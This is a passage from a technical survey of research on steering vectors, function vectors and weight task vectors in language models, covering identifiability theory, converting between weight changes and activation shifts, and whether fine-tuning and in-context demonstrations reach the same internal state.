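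The rescaling of the stream before each layer also weakens the equivalence. If the stream contained only the added vector, the extra 5 would shrink the first coordinate from 1 to 0.2 after rescaling. If the rest of the stream had a length of 20, at right angles to both coordinates, the first coordinate would shrink by only about 3 per cent. An addition in an ignored direction therefore has little effect if it is small relative to the rest of the stream, but a large one shrinks everything else.

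Venkatesh and Kurapath tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B on five traits, including formality and sentiment. They added random unit vectors orthogonal to a steering vector and scored the resulting text with classifiers. The average difference was 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below their threshold of 0.2 for a negligible difference. Vectors from two extraction methods also had similar effects, though their cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32.

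These results are weaker than the theory. A vector of length one may be tiny next to the steering vector. When the added perpendicular vectors were instead as long as the steering vector, Qwen's output scores changed about as much as they had under steering. The later layers responded to these directions, even if the trait classifiers detected little difference.

The researchers point out that this change was smaller than the change from replacing the steering vector with a random one. In Qwen, the ratio of the first change to the second was between 0.67 and 0.73. But the distance between two perpendicular vectors of equal length is $\sqrt{2}$ times their length, so distance alone predicts a ratio of about 0.71. The ratios for Llama, between 0.47 and 0.68, are better evidence that the perpendicular directions matter less.

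Their estimate of how many directions don't matter has a similar problem. They counted the directions in which activations vary over 200 prompts, and found about 60 out of 4,096 in Llama. But activations from 200 prompts can't vary in more than 200 directions, regardless of how many the later layers use. The argument from ignored directions still holds as a warning, but these experiments don't measure how many directions are ignored.

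### Models with the same predictions

A related body of theory considers two models that make identical predictions, and derives how far their internal states can differ. In a language model, the probability of token y after prompt x has the form

$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}}$$

where f(x) is the final state and g(y) is the output vector for the token. The log-odds between two tokens a and b are then $f(x)\cdot(g(a)-g(b))$. If a second model, with f′ and g′, makes the same predictions, then

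$$f'(x)\cdot(g'(a)-g'(b)) = f(x)\cdot(g(a)-g(b))$$

Each pair of tokens gives one linear equation for f′(x). If the state has M numbers, and M pairs of tokens have linearly independent differences in both models, these equations have exactly one solution. Roeder and colleagues conclude that f′(x) = A f(x), with the same invertible matrix A for every prompt. They call the requirement on the tokens the diversity condition.

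The matrix A can stretch the space as well as rotate it. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but tripling the first coordinate turns them into (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8. A second model could have the tripled states and make the same predictions if it divided the first coordinate of every output vector by three. Behaviour therefore doesn't determine cosine similarities, but it does determine whether two differences are equal, because an equation such as $v_1 - v_2 = v_3 - v_4$ still holds after A is applied to every vector. The test of whether the difference between two relations is the same in a list and in a quiz relies on this property.

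Marconato and colleagues prove, without the diversity condition, that two models make the same predictions if and only if an invertible linear map relates the parts of their states and output vectors that affect the predictions. The remaining parts can differ arbitrarily, so vectors that are parallel in one model may not be parallel in another outside the subspaces that affect the predictions.

These theorems cover only the final state, whereas researchers insert function vectors much earlier. Nelson and colleagues extend the theory to earlier layers. If later layers stretch or shrink small distances by at most a factor of 1 + L, and the outputs are identifiable, then two models' states agree up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error of at most

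$$\epsilon = c\,\sqrt{2L + L^2}\;\Delta$$

where c and Δ don't depend on the model. With L = 0 the agreement is exact. But if later layers ignore a direction, they shrink distances along it to zero, which no finite L allows. The guarantee therefore fails in just the case that makes steering vectors ambiguous.

All of this compares separately trained models. Within one model, researchers can read the state directly, so they know which vector the model computed but are uncertain which part of it the model uses.

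### From a representation to a concept

Linking a state to a concept requires assumptions about how text arises. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that discrete latent concepts c generate both the prompt and the next token. They prove that the final state is then approximately

$$f(x) \approx A\,\big[\log p(c_i \mid x)\big]_i + b$$

where $c_i$ runs over every combination of concept values. This is the closest formal link between a model's activations and the Bayesian posterior, and it favours the logarithmic scale over the probability scale, at least in the final layer.

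The approximation requires the diversity condition, and it requires that the prompt and the next token together leave almost no doubt about the concepts and that the tokens used in the proof carry similar information about them. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) derives a similar result, assuming that the prompt alone leaves almost no doubt. The theory is therefore least informative about posteriors of 0.5 or 0.8, where the test for evidence tracking matters most.

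The concepts in this theorem are also broader than a task. The next token depends on the prompt only through c, so after "big →", c must include the word "big" as well as the antonym relation. One generally cannot recover the posterior from the state either, because twenty yes-or-no concepts have over a million combinations, far more than the 4,096 numbers in a typical state.

Separating a linear mixture into individual concepts requires further conditions, as *Complete or Sparse* (2026) also stresses. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, use pairs of texts that differ in several unknown concepts. They assume that the final state is a linear function of the concepts, and train a small network to reconstruct the difference between the two texts' final states from a short code. Without further constraints,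 the code recovers the changes in the concepts up to an invertible linear map. If the code must also have as few nonzero entries as possible, it recovers them up to their order and scale.

Sparsity helps because mixing concepts makes a change between prompts show up in more coordinates. If two prompts differ in relation but not in format, the change is (1, 0). Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees turns it into (0.71, 0.71), which has two nonzero entries instead of one. The method works only if, for every pair of concepts, each sometimes changes while the other stays fixed. If every antonym prompt were a quiz and every plural prompt a list, no method of this kind could separate relation from format. Even when the method works, a person still has to recognise one of the entries as "antonym".

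### A subspace recovered from labelled tasks

In a simpler setting, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, show what data from several tasks can determine. Each input x is a list of d numbers with a Gaussian distribution, mean zero and known covariance Λ. In task t, the output is

$$y = (U\beta_t)\cdot x + \text{noise}$$

where U has r columns at right angles to one another and $\beta_t$ is a list of r numbers. All tasks share U, so their coefficients lie in one r-dimensional "concept subspace". The noise must be uncorrelated with the input.

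The proof uses the average of x times y within each task. Since the average of $xx^\top$ is Λ,

$$m_t = \mathbb{E}[xy \mid t] = \Lambda U \beta_t \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Lambda^{-1}m_t = U\beta_t$$

Each labelled task thus identifies one vector in the subspace. If the $\beta_t$ of the tasks span all r dimensions, these vectors span the whole subspace. The tasks don't determine the axes within it, because rotating the columns of U and every $\beta_t$ to match leaves all the predictions unchanged.

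For example, let x have three independent coordinates with variance one. If y = x₁ in one task and y = x₂ in another, their averages are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which together determine a plane. Now add the tasks y = −x₁ and y = −x₂ and pool the data without labels. The average is zero, so it contains no information about the plane. The same happens whenever the average of β over tasks is zero:

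$$\mathbb{E}[xy] = \Lambda U\,\mathbb{E}[\beta] = 0$$

This limit applies to the average, but pooled data can still reveal the concept subspace without task labels. If Λ is the identity, β has a standard Gaussian prior and the noise is independent with variance σ², the average of $y^2 xx^\top$ is $(r+\sigma^2)I + 2UU^\top$, which is larger along the concept subspace than elsewhere.

The proposition concerns inputs and outputs, and doesn't establish that a transformer stores β in its activations. Tang and colleagues tested that hypothesis with 34 factual relations, such as country and capital, using 12 demonstrations per prompt. They looked for directions in which the state at the last token varied together with the output vectors of the correct answers. In Llama 3 8B, 73 of 4,096 dimensions captured 98 per cent of this shared variation at layer 30. They then patched parts of the state from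 a run with correct demonstrations into a run without a consistent task. They repeated the test in Qwen2.5 7B and with English–French translation, where the competing demonstrations were in Spanish.

| Part of the state patched | Llama, facts | Qwen, facts | Llama, translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 32.5% | about 0% |
| Everything outside the subspace | 40.0% | 21.0% | 0.7% |
| Concept subspace | 60.5% | 53.0% | 29.6% |
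| Whole state | 65.5% | 57.0% | 52.6% |
| Correct demonstrations, no patch | 66.0% | 57.0% | 73.0% |

On facts, patching the subspace restored 79 per cent of the lost accuracy in Llama and 84 per cent in Qwen. Patching in the subspace from a different relation made Llama follow that relation 58.8 per cent of the time, compared with 2.3 per cent for a random subspace of the same size. The rest of the state mattered more when the changes produced by demonstrations were instead added to a run without demonstrations. Adding only the changes outside the subspace gave an accuracy that rose from 39 per cent with one demonstration to 58 per cent with 12.

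These experiments may have located the answer instead of the task. Both runs used the same query, so the source state at layer 30 of 32 may already have contained the answer, and the researchers had chosen the subspace for its relation to the answers' output vectors. Patching also had almost no effect before about layer 15, whereas function vectors work best in early and middle layers. Using different queries in the two runs would test whether patching transfers the task or the answer.

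The subspace also looked stable across formats. States for the same task in three formats had a mean cosine similarity of 0.98 within the subspace and 0.79 outside it. But prompts with the same answer would also look alike in a subspace that encodes answers, so this result is ambiguous in the same way.

### A fairer test of uniqueness

From outputs alone, researchers can identify only a behaviour, which many different internal states could produce. By intervening on one model, they can identify a vector v up to differences in directions that don't affect the later layers. With several labelled tasks and linear assumptions, they can at most identify a subspace up to rotation. Labelling a single axis of that subspace "antonym" requires further assumptions, such as sparse changes between prompts.

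Rotating the state but not the weights that read it changes the output, as Yan and colleagues found with their triangle of task vectors. So some vectors in the subspace work better than others, and a task can have a fixed position relative to the later layers even though its coordinates are arbitrary.

A fair test of uniqueness would insert each of two vectors for the same task in turn and compare the full next-token distributions over many queries, formats and insertion strengths. If the distributions always match, the vectors are equivalent, whatever their cosine similarity. Accuracy is too coarse for this test because it depends only on the top answer.

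Existing results rule out strict equivalence between some methods. Activation task vectors do better than function vectors on text classification, and learned vectors work at some layers and positions where extracted vectors have almost no effect. These vectors might still share a component that specifies the task. To test this, researchers could estimate the shared component on one set of prompts, remove it from each vector, and check on new prompts whether each vector loses its effect.

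## From weight changes to activation shifts

All the vectors compared so far are directions in a model's activations, whereas fine-tuning changes its weights. The fifth test is whether training on a task works through the same state that demonstrations produce. For this, we need to know how changing the weights affects the activations.

### Task vectors made of weights

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, defined the weight task vector as

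$$\tau = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \theta_{\text{pretrained}}$$

A weight task vector has one entry for every weight in the model, which comes to six billion for GPT-J. A function vector for the same model has 4,096 entries. A weight task vector permanently changes how the model processes every prompt, while an activation task vector, despite the similar name, changes one layer's state during a single run.

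Ilharco and colleagues edited models by adding λτ to the pretrained weights, with λ chosen on validation data. They tested addition on eight image classification tasks with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Adding the vectors for two tasks produced one model with 98.9 per cent of the accuracy of two separately fine-tuned models. To test subtraction, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8 to 0.8 per cent, with little loss of fluency.

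They also combined vectors by analogy. To classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative without any labelled Yelp reviews, they used

$$\tau_{\text{Yelp, sentiment}} = \tau_{\text{Amazon, sentiment}} + \tau_{\text{Yelp, text}} - \tau_{\text{Amazon, text}}$$

where the "text" vectors came from ordinary language modelling on the reviews. In T5-base, this gave an accuracy of 93.0 per cent, compared with 92.3 per cent for training on Amazon labels alone and 93.4 per cent for training on Yelp labels. Todd and colleagues' formula for naming the capital of the last item in a list has the same form.

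One might expect addition to work because the model's output is nearly linear in small weight changes. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested this by applying the same weight task vectors to a linear approximation of CLIP. With all eight vectors added, average accuracy in a medium-sized model fell from 75.5 to 65.0 per cent, so linearity isn't the whole explanation. They argue that addition requires a property they call weight disentanglement:

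$$f\Big(x;\,\theta_0+\sum_t \alpha_t\tau_t\Big) = \sum_t g_t(x;\,\alpha_t\tau_t) + g_0(x)$$

Here $g_t$ is zero for every input outside task t, and $g_0$ is zero for every input in any of the tasks, so each vector affects the model only on its own task's inputs. Fine-tuning the linear approximation from the start strengthened this property and raised the accuracy to 81.3 per cent.

The definition assumes that no input belongs to two tasks. This is reasonable for traffic signs and satellite photographs, but "big" is a valid input for both the antonym task and the association task. During in-context learning, the model has to determine which task applies to such a word, and this account of weight task vectors does not address that problem.

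### What a weight change does to an activation

Suppose that a layer multiplies its input a(x) by a matrix W and adds a constant vector b, the bias. Xu and colleagues write the effect of both fine-tuning and steering on the layer's output in one form:

$$\Delta h = \Delta W\,a(x) + \Delta b$$

A steering vector is a change in the bias, so it shifts the output by the same amount for every input. LoRA changes only the weight matrix W, while ordinary fine-tuning can change both W and the bias. A steering vector can be turned into a weight change by adding it to the bias. The bias then acts at every token, whereas experiments with function vectors usually add the vector only at the last token.

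The reverse is harder, because the shift $\Delta W\,a(x)$ depends on the input. The simplest case is a matrix of rank one, $\Delta W = uv^\top$, which gives

$$\Delta W\,a(x) = u\,\big(v\cdot a(x)\big)$$

The shift always lies along u, but its size and sign depend on how well the input matches v. With u = (2, 0) and v = (0.5, 0.5), the matrix is

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

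| Input a(x) | v·a(x) | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | (2, 0) |
| (2, 0) | 1 | (2, 0) |
| (1, −1) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | (−2, 0) |

Adding the vector (2, 0) reproduces the weight change exactly for the inputs (1, 1) and (2, 0). For (1, −1), it adds a shift that the weight change doesn't produce, and for (−1, −1), it shifts the activation in the opposite direction to the weight change. The weight change acts as a constant vector only on inputs that share the same value of v·a(x). A matrix of higher rank is a sum of rank-one terms, so the direction of the shift can also vary between inputs.

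This could make fine-tuning look simpler than it is. If a model is trained on antonym lists and v·a(x) is similar for all such lists, the activation shift will be nearly constant on them. But the same weight change might have no effect, or the opposite effect, on quizzes or ordinary prose.

### Writing a prompt as a weight change

A weight change can reproduce the effect of demonstrations on a given query. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, derive it from the attention output at the last token. Let this output be a(x) for the query alone and a(C, x) when demonstrations C precede it, and let δ be the difference. The next matrix, W, should give the same result without the demonstrations as it originally gave with them:

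$$(W+\Delta W)\,a(x) = W\,a(C,x)$$

Many matrices satisfy this equation. The one with the smallest entries, measured by the sum of their squares, is

$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a(x)^\top}{\|a(x)\|^2}$$

This matrix has rank one. For example, suppose W is the identity matrix and the demonstrations move the attention output from (1, 1) to (3, 1). Then δ = (2, 0), and the formula gives the same ΔW as in the rank-one example.

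That matrix works for this query but not necessarily for others. If the demonstrations also shift a query with a(x) = (1, −1) by (2, 0), the matrix does nothing there, and the formula gives a different one:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

Dherin and colleagues also show that the smallest update isn't the only one of rank one. Replacing $a(x)^\top/\|a(x)\|^2$ with $w^\top/(w\cdot a(x))$ works for any w that isn't at right angles to a(x). Choosing w = (1, 0) gives a matrix that shifts both queries correctly:

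$$\begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

However, no matrix could shift both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) by (2, 0), because negating a matrix's input negates its output. Producing the same shift for all inputs requires changing the bias.

Real transformers also add the attention output directly to the residual stream, so reproducing the demonstrations' effect requires adding a vector equal to δ at each layer as well as changing W. Dherin and colleagues liken this added vector to an activation task vector, but it depends on the query and differs from layer to layer. They tested the full construction in a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression. The outputs with demonstrations differed from those with changed weights by about 0.000001.

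The equivalence is exact, but it explains little about how the model learns from demonstrations. Calculating the update requires a(C, x), which comes from running the model with the demonstrations. The theorem also holds for meaningless prompts, untrained networks and networks without attention. Dherin and colleagues write the successive updates as steps of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that one can do this for any sequence of updates by choosing a suitable loss. In one special case, with simplified attention and hand-picked weights, the update is an actual gradient step on the squared error.

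To get one weight change for all queries, they fitted a single matrix to the updates for up to 100 queries. In a one-layer regression model, the error on new queries fell as they fitted the matrix to more queries. The matrix is still an approximation, since the exact update varies with the query.

### Replacing fine-tuning with activation shifts

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, asked when steering can do the work of fine-tuning. Their argument is easiest to follow for an MLP that computes $y = W_2\,\phi(W_1h)$, where φ is a nonlinear function applied to each number. For small changes in the weights, fine-tuning shifts the output by

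$$\Delta y \approx \Delta W_2\,\phi(W_1h) + W_2 D\,\Delta W_1 h$$

where D is a diagonal matrix containing the slopes of φ. Adding a vector Δh before the MLP gives

$$\Delta y \approx W_2 D\,W_1\,\Delta h$$

Both formulas omit errors that grow with the square of the change, so they may fail for large changes. Steering before the MLP also has no counterpart to the $\Delta W_2$ term, which a vector added after the MLP can supply. Adila and colleagues intervene later still, after the MLP's output joins the residual stream, so that the shift can also make up for changes in attention.

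At that point, the fine-tuned model's state minus the original model's state is always a perfect substitute for fine-tuning, but it differs for each input. Adila and colleagues therefore trained small adapters that calculate the shift as $\Delta h = BAh$, where h is the current state and A and B are thin matrices. They placed one at every layer of four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On average over six benchmarks, accuracy was within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning, although the adapters had at most 0.04 per cent as many parameters as the model.

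When the researchers instead trained a single constant vector for each layer, average accuracy was 1.7 to 4.7 points below full fine-tuning, so the adapter result doesn't show that a fixed vector can replace fine-tuning. The largest gap was 11.8 points, for Qwen 3 4B on nested list operations, compared with 3.1 for the adapters. Constant vectors have far fewer parameters than those adapters, which could explain part of the difference. Rank-one adapters are a closer comparison because they have only about twice as many parameters as the vectors. They can also scale a fixed direction according to the input, as in the example with u and v. Their average gap was 0.9 to 2.8 points, smaller than that of the constant vectors in three of the four models.

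Even an input-dependent shift can't always match fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the MLP's output weights changes only the MLP's contribution to the residual stream. A linear adapter applied after that contribution has been added acts on the sum, so it can't in general adjust the MLP's output separately from the rest of the stream.

### Deriving a vector from an adapter

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, start from weight changes that fine-tuning has already produced and calculate steering vectors from them. They multiply a LoRA adapter by a strength s, where 0 gives the original model and 1 the fine-tuned one, and approximate the resulting state by

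$$h(x,s) \approx h(x,0) + s\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial s}(x,0)$$

The derivative depends on the prompt, so they average it over many prompts to get one steering vector. This creates two kinds of error. Because the state doesn't change in a straight line as s increases, the approximation has an error of at most

$$\frac{s^2}{2}\sum_i \max\left|\frac{\partial^2 h_i}{\partial s^2}\right|$$

where i runs over the entries of the state. Averaging adds an error because the derivative varies between prompts. Its mean square is at most $L^2Q^2/2$, where L is the largest distance between two input activations and Q is the fastest rate at which the derivative changes with the activation.

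In the rank-one example, the output is linear in s, so only the averaging error remains. The shifts for (1, 1) and (1, −1) are (2, 0) and (0, 0), and their average is (1, 0). This average is a distance of 1 from each shift, so the mean squared error is 1. With L = 2 and Q = √2, the bound is 4.

Kunda and colleagues trained adapters for three styles of answer: elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language. They then measured how often three models used the requested styles, alone and in combination. The table shows averages over the three styles for two methods, adding the adapters' weight changes and using steering vectors derived from adapters.

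| Model | Weight changes | Vectors at every layer | Vector at one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 89.4% | 76.4% | 55.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 76.7% | 32.6% | 40.7% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 68.5% | 33.7% | 31.8% |

The conversion kept most of the effect in Qwen, about half in Gemma and less than half in Mistral. The loss was greatest for analogies. In Mistral, the weight changes produced analogies 77.5 per cent of the time, while vectors at every layer produced them only 0.3 per cent of the time.

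The derived vectors still worked better than vectors computed from differences between mean activations. With steering at one layer, they averaged 42.6 per cent across the three models, against 27.4 per cent for mean differences. Adjusting how the adapters combine, so as to reduce the two errors, raised the average to 46.4 per cent. The adapters therefore contain useful constant directions, but much of what they learned can't be reduced to such directions.

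### Turning a steering vector into a weight edit

Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, convert in the other direction. Instead of changing the bias, they build a rank-one change to a weight matrix W from a steering vector s of length one:

$$\Delta W = s\,r^\top, \qquad r = \sum_i \operatorname{sign}(\mu\cdot v_i)\,\sigma_i v_i$$

Here μ is the average input to W on the texts used to compute s. The $v_i$ are perpendicular input directions from the singular value decomposition of W, and $\sigma_i$ is the factor by which W stretches each one. For the average input, the edit always gives a shift in the direction of s:

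$$\Delta W\mu = s\sum_i \sigma_i\,|\mu\cdot v_i|$$

For any other input, the shift is s times r·a(x), which may be zero or negative. If W is the identity matrix, with the coordinate axes as its $v_i$, then μ = (1, 1) and s = (1, 0) give the same ΔW as in the rank-one example. This ΔW shifts (1, 1) in the intended direction, doesn't shift (1, −1), and shifts (−1, −1) in the opposite direction.

Adding two edits is the same as making one edit from the sum of their steering vectors only if both use the same μ. Perin and colleagues estimate μ separately for each trait, so in practice the rule is approximate. Even so, three edits applied together to Llama 3.1 8B suppressed all three targeted traits.

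The weight edits often had stronger effects than the steering vectors they were based on. In the same model, the score for a tendency to hallucinate was 17 without intervention, 62 with steering and 99 with the weight edit. The edit also offered a better trade-off between the trait and general knowledge when both methods used the same layer, the same point within that layer and the same range of strengths.

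Perin and colleagues attribute this advantage to storing the intervention in the weights. But a bias change is also stored in the weights, and it would act exactly like a constant steering vector at every token. A more likely reason is that the edit's strength depends on the input, so the edit isn't equivalent to the vector it came from.

### Comparing fine-tuning across models

Two models with different architectures have no common set of weights, so one can't compare their weight task vectors directly. Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, compare what fine-tuning does to their behaviour instead. They use image–text models, which score how well an image matches a text prompt by the cosine similarity between two vectors. For a set of images and prompts, they record how much fine-tuning changes each score:

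$$D_{ij} = \text{score}_{\text{after}}(\text{image}_i, \text{prompt}_j) - \text{score}_{\text{before}}(\text{image}_i, \text{prompt}_j)$$

The size of this table doesn't depend on the model. Park and Cho compared the tables for six model families and eight tasks. Different models fine-tuned on the same task had a mean cosine similarity of 0.473, while one model fine-tuned on different tasks had a mean of 0.227. However, two satellite-image tasks had a similarity of 0.573, above the mean for the same task across models.

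With a similarity of 0.473, the models' tables still differ a lot. If each table is the sum of a shared part of length c and a model-specific part of length e, and all these parts are at right angles to one another, the similarity between two models' tables is $c^2/(c^2+e^2)$. A value of 0.473 makes e slightly larger than c. Park and Cho likewise estimate that the two parts are about equal in size.

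The shared part is still useful. Park and Cho took tables for two tasks from two other models and fitted a linear change to the target model's last layer for each, using unlabelled images and class names. Adding both changes raised average accuracy on the two tasks from 61.0 per cent to 79.1 and 72.6 per cent. These increases were 80 and 74 per cent of the gain from using the target's own tables. Random tables of the same size lowered accuracy to about 32 per cent.

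Some agreement between models is expected because any model that learns to read digits must raise the score between a picture of a seven and the prompt for seven. The tables also record only final scores, so they don't show whether the models changed in the same way internally. Even within one target model, the linear change fitted from another model's table had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 with the one fitted from the target's own table, so rather different edits can produce most of the same improvement.

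### Convertible does not mean identical

The two-task example shows why converting a weight change into an activation shift isn't enough to connect fine-tuning with the latent concept. Training can make "small" a more likely answer to "big" either by raising the prior on the antonym task or by altering the association task. In both cases, subtracting the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's gives a shift that reproduces the new behaviour. But only a change in the prior should move the model towards the state that antonym demonstrations produce.

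Adila and colleagues provide some evidence that training can push weights and activations in the same direction. When they trained a LoRA adapter and an activation adapter together in Llama 3.2 1B, the two produced strongly aligned shifts. Their analysis suggests this happens because both adapters begin by correcting the same errors. To get the full benefit of combining them, they had to make the adapters' shifts differ.

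That experiment compares two things trained together on the same examples. A function vector comes from a model that has read demonstrations but has had no further training on the task. Being able to convert a weight change into an activation shift therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning produces the function vector. Testing that requires comparing the activations of actual fine-tuned and prompted models.

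## Do fine-tuning and demonstrations reach the same internal state?

In *IA2*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025) compared a model's internal state when given demonstrations with its state after fine-tuning. They gave the model a few labelled examples as demonstrations and recorded the outputs of its attention layers while it answered new queries. They then fine-tuned the same model on those examples, gave it the queries alone, and recorded the attention outputs again.

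The two sets of outputs were most alike near the model's input and output. In Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, they differed most in the middle layers. Mishra and colleagues conclude that demonstrations and fine-tuning adapt a model in different ways.

### Training on the prompted activations

The researchers then tested whether it helps to train a model towards the activations that demonstrations produce.

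1. For each training example, use the other examples as demonstrations, let the model answer, and save its attention outputs at every layer.
2. Remove the demonstrations and train a small LoRA adapter until the query alone produces similar attention outputs.
3. Fine-tune on the correct answers as usual.

The table gives accuracies for Qwen3 4B with four training examples.

| Dataset | Demonstrations | Fine-tuning | Matching only | Matching, then fine-tuning |
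|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 85.4% | 65.2% | 82.7% | 90.4% |
| Financial sentiment | 63.6% | 67.4% | 63.1% | 78.7% |
| StrategyQA (true or false) | 66.0% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 62.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.4% | 70.9% | 77.4% | 73.6% |

A change in the weights can therefore bring a model closer to its prompted state, and this usually helps, but ordinary fine-tuning on the same four examples doesn't produce that change.

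This result may be due more to training on only four examples than to fine-tuning itself. On SST-2, the fine-tuned models were 20 points less accurate than the prompted model, and their accuracy varied widely between runs. A model that has barely learned the task will differ from a prompted model whatever the training method. Matching activations also provides thousands of target numbers per layer, whereas an ordinary SST-2 example provides one label. On GSM8K, training a Llama model on the prompted model's full output probabilities gave 36.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 28.2 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning. Combining ordinary fine-tuning with activation matching gave 37.0 per cent, so both kinds of richer target helped about equally in that case.

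Mishra and colleagues also compared the weight changes. Ordinary fine-tuning changed the weights in directions almost orthogonal to those used by matching, while models trained in both stages shared about 39 per cent of their directions with models trained only to match. But two random sets of eight directions in a space of 2,000 dimensions overlap by only 0.4 per cent on average, so we would expect any two unrelated runs to be nearly orthogonal. The two-stage models also start from the matched weights, so some of their overlap with the match-only models is built in.

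### Clusters by subject and by answer

Earlier evidence also pointed to a difference. In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) used 9,181 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects. They fine-tuned models to about the accuracy that the originals reached with five demonstrations, so that they weren't comparing a good model with a poor one. At each layer, they clustered the states at the last token of the prompt.

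With demonstrations, the early layers grouped the questions by subject. In Llama 3 8B, the match between clusters and subjects, on a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (perfect match), was 0.82 with five demonstrations and less than 0.27 with none. The early layers of the fine-tuned model looked much like those of the original. Fine-tuning mainly changed the second half of the network, where states clustered by answer (A, B, C or D). The match between clusters and answers was about 0.25 for the fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and below 0.05 for the prompted one.

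In Llama 3 70B, this difference nearly disappeared. The match with the answers was about 0.45 after fine-tuning and 0.35 to 0.40 with demonstrations. Doimo and colleagues suggest that the two methods converge as models become more accurate.

States in the third or fourth layer may cluster by subject simply because prompts on the same subject shared most of their text. The demonstrations came from a set with only five questions per subject. If each prompt used demonstrations from its own subject, all the five-demonstration prompts on chemistry contained the same five examples.

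Comparing clusters also can't show whether two methods add the same task vector, because adding one vector to every state leaves the distances between clusters unchanged. Fine-tuning and demonstrations could therefore group the questions the same way while shifting the states in different directions. They could also shift the states identically and still group the questions differently.

### Six tasks with sixteen examples

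Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, measured the shift itself in Qwen2.5 0.5B on six tasks: antonyms, capitals, past tenses, English–French translation, doubling a number and adding seven to it. Each method used the same 16 examples, one as demonstrations and four as training data for gradient descent. One of these four, context distillation, trains the model without demonstrations to match the output probabilities of the model with them.

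In another set of runs, frontier AI models acted as "editors". They could run the small model up to 50 times and change any of its weights directly, but they couldn't compute gradients. The researchers told the editors nothing about in-context learning.

They subtracted the original model's state without demonstrations from the state each method produced, then averaged the difference over the test queries. They compared this average shift with the shift caused by demonstrations. The table shows the cosine similarity between the two shifts, averaged over the layers that the weight change could affect.

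| Method | Accuracy | Same output as prompted model | Cosine of shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 89.3% | – | – |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 86.5% | 81% | 0.41 |
| Context distillation | 88.0% | 83% | 0.42 |
| LoRA | 87.9% | 81% | 0.43 |
| Rank-one fine-tuning | 88.2% | 83% | 0.54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 as editor | 88.5% | 83% | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 as editor | 90.4% | 85% | 0.67 |
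| Gemini 4 Argon as editor | 93.0% | 87% | 0.71 |
| GPT-6 Astra as editor | 92.6% | 85% | 0.51 |

The editors' accuracy figures cover only finished runs. Including unfinished runs lowers accuracy to 80.5 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 87.6 per cent for Gemini. Many editors also wrote extra examples from their own knowledge, so their accuracy doesn't measure the effect of 16 examples alone. The original model scored 0.3 per cent without demonstrations or training.

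The high agreement between fine-tuned and prompted models is close to what any two accurate models would show. Based on their accuracies on each task, both would be right on 77 to 79 per cent of the items if their mistakes were unrelated. When the prompted model was wrong, the fine-tuned models made the same mistake 13 to 18 per cent of the time, which adds one or two points to the expected agreement. The observed agreement is only slightly higher than that total. The editors' models repeated 12 to 20 per cent of the prompted model's mistakes, so errors don't distinguish the two approaches.

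After the last layer, the cosine was 0.72 to 0.82 for the four gradient methods and 0.67 to 0.87 for the editors. Skianis and Likas point out that any accurate update should end up near the prompted model, since both must favour the same answers. The averages over layers are more informative. They were 0.41 to 0.54 for gradient methods, compared with 0 to 0.14 for random weight changes of the same size.

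Some of this similarity could come from the format. The untrained model usually copied its input, so every method had to teach it to treat "Input:" and "Output:" as a question and an answer. Demonstrations of any of the six tasks would teach this too, and random weight changes don't control for it. Comparing the shift from antonym training with the shift from capital-city demonstrations would show how much of the similarity is specific to the task.

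Success doesn't require a shift similar to the one demonstrations produce. In Llama 3.2 1B, Gemini's edits reached 100 per cent on both number tasks, with cosines of 0.01 and 0.00. A similar shift doesn't guarantee success either. A script that wrote the demonstrations' average shift into one unit of the MLP had a cosine of 0.87, higher than any method in the table, but averaged only 59 per cent accuracy. It did well on antonyms and capitals but got almost nothing right on the number tasks.

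### Task vectors written into the weights

The editors often used the same construction as this script. In 89 of 138 annotated runs, their main strategy was to insert an activation task vector. They typically ran the small model with and without demonstrations, subtracted the states at the last token, and stored the difference v in an MLP unit. The unit also needs a detector k, a vector that matches the end of an "Input: … Output:" prompt. For an MLP input x, the unit adds approximately

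$$(k\cdot x)^2\,v$$

to the residual stream. A prompt in the right format gives k·x ≈ 1 and receives the whole vector. Ordinary text with k·x = 0.1 receives at most about 1 per cent of it.

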